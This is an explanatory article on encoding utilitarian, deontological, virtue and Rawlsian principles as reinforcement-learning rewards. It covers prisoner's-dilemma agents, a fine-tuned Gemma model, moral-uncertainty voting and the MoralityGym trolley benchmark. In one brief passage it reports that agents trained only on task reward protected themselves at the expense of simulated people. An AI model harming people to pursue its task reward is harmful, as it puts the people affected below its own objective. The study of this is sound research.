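Utilitarianism judges an act by its effect on everyone's total well-being, deontology by whether it follows a rule, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses. Tennant and colleagues defined one reward for utilitarianism, one for deontology, and three for virtue ethics.

Suppose the other player cooperated in the last round but defects in this one. If the agent cooperates, it gets 1 point and the other player gets 4. If it defects, both get 2. The rewards are then:

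| Reward | Formula | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | The agent's own points | 1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference in points ÷ total points) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 5 | 0 |
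| Mixed virtue | Average of equality and kindness, with kindness rescaled to 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The selfish and equality rewards favour defecting here, and the others favour cooperating. The moral agents receive only the moral reward, so nobody has to weigh it against the game's points, unlike in the civility game.

The formulas have some apparent weaknesses. Cooperating always raises the joint total by 1, so a utilitarian agent should cooperate even with a partner who defects every round and earns 4 points to the agent's 1. The equality reward is 1 both when the two players cooperate and when they both defect, so it gives two defectors no reason to start cooperating.

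### Moral agents and selfish partners

The agents learned by Q-learning over 10,000 rounds and observed only both players' moves from the previous round. Tennant and colleagues repeated every pairing 100 times.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents never defected, even against the selfish agent, which exploited them in every run. The equality agent protected itself by defecting against the selfish agent. But two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half the runs, and an equality agent exploited the four cooperative types in 15 to 20 percent of runs. As a result, the equality agent produced less equality in the main experiment than agents that had no reward for equality. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate with the four cooperative types.

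It is odd that the deontological agent doesn't defend itself against defectors, because its norm only forbids defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. If the partner has just defected, both moves earn a reward of 0. The Q-values started at 0 and would stay tied in that situation, so the program presumably broke ties in favour of cooperating. An agent that broke ties the other way would defect in return each time and still obey the norm.

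The selfish agent exploited its partners less often in games with different payoffs. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, it exploited the four cooperative types in 56 to 57 percent of runs. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays each player most, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. There the selfish agent exploited its partners in at most 43 percent of runs.

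A game character with one of these four rewards would be a dependable ally for a considerate player, but a selfish player could exploit it indefinitely. The mixed agent was meant to combine equality and kindness, but it behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent. Tennant and colleagues found that it became more defensive only when equality had a very high weight.

### The same rewards for a language model

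In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model, Gemma 2, with the utilitarian and deontological rewards. The prompt showed a table of points for "action1" and "action2" without mentioning the prisoner's dilemma or cooperation, so that the model couldn't simply recall what it had read about the game. The payoffs were slightly different, in that a lone cooperator got 0 and two defectors got 1 each, and the penalty for breaking the norm was 3.

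In the main experiment, the opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move. A model trained on points alone learned to defect, although steady cooperation with this opponent would have earned it more points (3 a round, compared with 1 for steady defection). The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator. Models trained on points for the first half and on a moral reward for the second half ended up playing much like those trained on the moral reward throughout.

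Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games with new names for the actions. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator, but it mostly defected after a defection. It had learned the conditional policy that its norm permits, which the earlier Q-learning agent had not learned. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where the joint total is highest when both players defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raises the total, so "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" led to the same behaviour during training.

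Some of what the models learned also depended on the wording. Their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", and they tended to repeat their trained pattern in unrelated prompts that used the same action names but had no payoff table.

Models without this training also cooperate more in some games than in others. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that every language model it tested cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. This may be because the public goods game gives partial credit for partial contributions.

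### Acting on several theories at once

A designer may not be sure which ethical theory is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give each theory a credence, the designer's degree of belief in it, and let all the theories influence the agent's choice.

They tested this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. In one version, the agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, divert it towards two other people, or do nothing. With five people on the main track, the scores are:

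| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as much worse than diverting.

The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory, then add the results. With 10 percent credence in utilitarianism and 90 percent in deontology, pushing scores 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.7, diverting scores −1.1 and doing nothing scores −0.5, so the agent does nothing. If the utilitarian scores were instead −100, −200 and −500, they would express the same preferences in smaller units. But pushing would then total −13.6, diverting −20.9 and doing nothing −50, so the agent would push the man, which is the worst option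 under deontology. Nobody knows how many deaths equal one broken rule, so there is no correct unit.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use voting, so that a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. In "variance voting", the program takes each theory's scores, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If every dilemma the agent meets is like this one, the votes are:

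| Option | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Total with equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | 0.98 | −1.37 | −0.20 |
| Divert the trolley | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −1.37 | 0.98 | −0.20 |

The agent diverts the trolley, which is neither theory's first choice but is acceptable under both. Diverting wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 percent, and multiplying one theory's scores by 100 does not change the result. In the full method, the votes come from Q-values, and the spread is an average over all the situations the agent meets. A theory's vote is therefore stronger in a dilemma where its Q-values differ more than usual.

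The alternative, "Nash voting", gives each theory an equal budget of votes, which a separate learner casts for it. The votes count in proportion to the theory's credence. In a single dilemma, each learner casts all its votes for the option its theory ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence always wins. The agent never diverts the trolley as a compromise, and the number of people on the track makes no difference. When the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, the learners sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people then affected the outcome.

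Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option neither theory would choose can change the agent's decision. In the ordinary trolley problem, there is one person on the side track, five on the main track and no option to push anyone. If all the dilemmas are alike, the agent diverts the trolley when the credence in utilitarianism is above 50 percent. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option that harms a great many people and scores −300 and −10 under the two theories. This option increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and five almost disappears after the division. With their numbers, the credence needed to divert the trolley rises from 50 to about 89 percent.

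Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Arrow's theorem, a result from the study of elections, shows that no voting rule without an element of chance can meet all three of these reasonable conditions: no single voter always decides, an option that everyone likes less than another never wins, and adding an irrelevant option does not change the winner. Ecoffet and Lehman leave the choice of method to the designer, who would also have to set the credences.

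### Fairness in the berry harvest

Judging actions by total welfare can justify treating a few people badly. The philosopher John Rawls proposed the maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built this principle into agents called RAWL-E.

Four agents gather berries on a grid. They lose health at every step, regain some by eating and can throw berries to one another. In one version, short agents can see only berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In another, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments are more productive than others. An agent's well-being is roughly the number of steps it could survive on its current health and berries.

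After each move, the program compares the lowest well-being in the group with what it was before the move. The agent gains 0.4 if its move raised the minimum, loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did something else, and otherwise gets 0. Suppose the agents can survive for 60, 40, 30 and 10 more steps, and a berry is worth 10 steps. If the first agent throws a berry to the last, the minimum rises to 20 and the first agent gains 0.4. If it throws the berry to the third agent instead, it loses 0.4, although that agent needs the berry too.

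Woodgate and colleagues compared RAWL-E agents with agents that learned only from the game's rewards. They lowered the RAWL-E agents' ordinary rewards so that these agents would not have an advantage just from receiving more reward. The RAWL-E groups had higher total and minimum welfare, shared more equally and survived longer.

A follow-up suggests that the effect of choosing a principle is less predictable than its name implies. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) present PriENE, an agent that averages the verdicts of utilitarianism, maximin and egalitarianism and adds the result to its ordinary reward. Each verdict is only "better", "worse" or "the same", so a principle can't dominate by using large numbers, but a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one.

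In this harvest, each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful. The averages over 1,000 games were:

| Principle | Total berries | Berries of the best-off agent | Berries of the worst-off agent | Inequality (0 is perfect equality) | Length of game (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriENE | 78.6 | 35.0 | 2.81 | 0.37 | 107 |
| Maximin | 79.5 | 38.0 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 106 |
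| Utilitarian | 77.1 | 42.9 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 101 |
| Egalitarian | 65.8 | 29.3 | 3.23 | 0.38 | 95 |
| Self-interest only | 69.1 | 35.5 | 2.06 | 0.43 | 95 |

The utilitarian group did not have the highest total, and the worst-off agent did barely better under maximin than under self-interest. Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasise that PriENE did better than each single principle on that principle's own measure. Some of these leads are tiny, such as 0.37 against 0.38 for inequality. They call the results preliminary and report only averages. No group was close to equal. Even under the egalitarian principle, the best-off agent had about nine times as many berries as the worst-off.

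### Ranked norms in 98 dilemmas

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) offer a broader test in *MoralityGym*, with 98 trolley problems on small grids. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal square, but loses 1 point per step and 100 if it is harmed. The program separately records which norms the agent breaks. The designer ranks the norms in a "morality chain", and different rankings represent different ethical views.

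The agent's moral score is a weighted average of how well it follows each norm. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, the next 200 and the one above that 20,200, so that a 1 percent improvement on a higher norm outweighs everything below it. In one dilemma, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it diverts the trolley, and one dies if it pushes him onto the track. With two norms, the scores work out as follows:

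| Option | Deaths | Score if "don't harm anyone personally" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the man | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, saving two lives by diverting the trolley adds only 0.002 to the score. A high average therefore shows that the agent obeyed the top norm but gives almost no information about how many people died.

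Rosen and colleagues trained agents in four ways and compared them with random play. These are three of the fourteen results they report:

| Dilemma and top norm | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Limit with a Lagrange multiplier | Constrained policy optimisation | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley or not; minimise human deaths | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.297 |
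| Push or divert; avoid personal harm | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.467 |
| Push, divert or self-sacrifice; avoid personal harm | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.955 |

The fixed penalty scored highest in all fourteen cases. Constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep the cost within a limit at each update, usually came second. Random play beat the Lagrange multiplier in thirteen cases and beat the agent trained only on the task in twelve. Agents trained only on the task tended to protect themselves at the expense of people, while those trained with the fixed penalty or constrained policy optimisation often sacrificed themselves.

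The multiplier's poor result contrasts with the Ubisoft and Doom experiments, where limits worked better than fixed penalties. The multiplier may have done poorly because its limit was impossible to meet, since someone gets hurt in a dilemma whatever the agent does. The researchers also call their penalty "expert" shaping, so its result may be partly due to the person who designed it. The benchmark reports each broken norm to the methods that use a moral cost, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can recognise a moral problem.

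### What the formulas leave out

Turning an ethical theory into a formula removes much of what philosophers mean by the theory. Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, follow Aristotle in describing a virtue as a trait that leads someone to do the right thing in the right situation for the right reasons. A brave person, for example, finds a balance between cowardice and recklessness. The kindness reward lacks this kind of balance. It gives an agent 5 points for cooperating with an exploiter, no matter how many times the agent has already done so, and therefore resembles a rule to always cooperate more than a virtue. The utilitarian reward uses the payoff table as given, and the table already determines whose welfare counts and how much. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents implement "very simplified forms of ethical systems".

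The games are also simplified. A player in the prisoner's dilemma has two moves, and one is labeled as defection. In a role-playing game, betrayal might mean telling a guard where a friend is hiding, and the game may not label that as defection. The deontological norm is easier to carry over to a larger game because it needs only a record of the other character's last action, whereas the utilitarian reward would require the points or welfare of everyone affected.

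Vishwanath and colleagues propose, but do not test, role-playing games as a better training ground. Their main example is Papers, Please, in which the player is an immigration officer who supports a family on a small salary. The officer can take bribes or let in spies who oppose a corrupt government, and the consequences may appear only much later. Such a game would test judgement far better than a payoff table, but delayed consequences are also hard for a learning agent, as they were for the Pac-Man agents trained on images.

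In their manifesto for hybrid methods, Tennant and colleagues present moral rewards as one way to combine a stated principle with learning. The reward makes the principle explicit, unlike values learned only from human feedback, and the agent learns how to apply it. Researchers can also use simulations to find problems, as they did when the selfish agent exploited the moral ones.

This is a good argument for writing the principle down, but the language-model experiment shows that a model can still fail to learn it in training. The utilitarian formula correctly described the joint total, but the model learned to cooperate even where cooperating lowered that total. Training on several games in which the same principle requires different moves might prevent this, and Tennant and colleagues suggest using other payoff structures and more complex games. The manifesto treats the choice of values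 as a separate question. It assumes that the system's user can supply a set of values and replace it with another.
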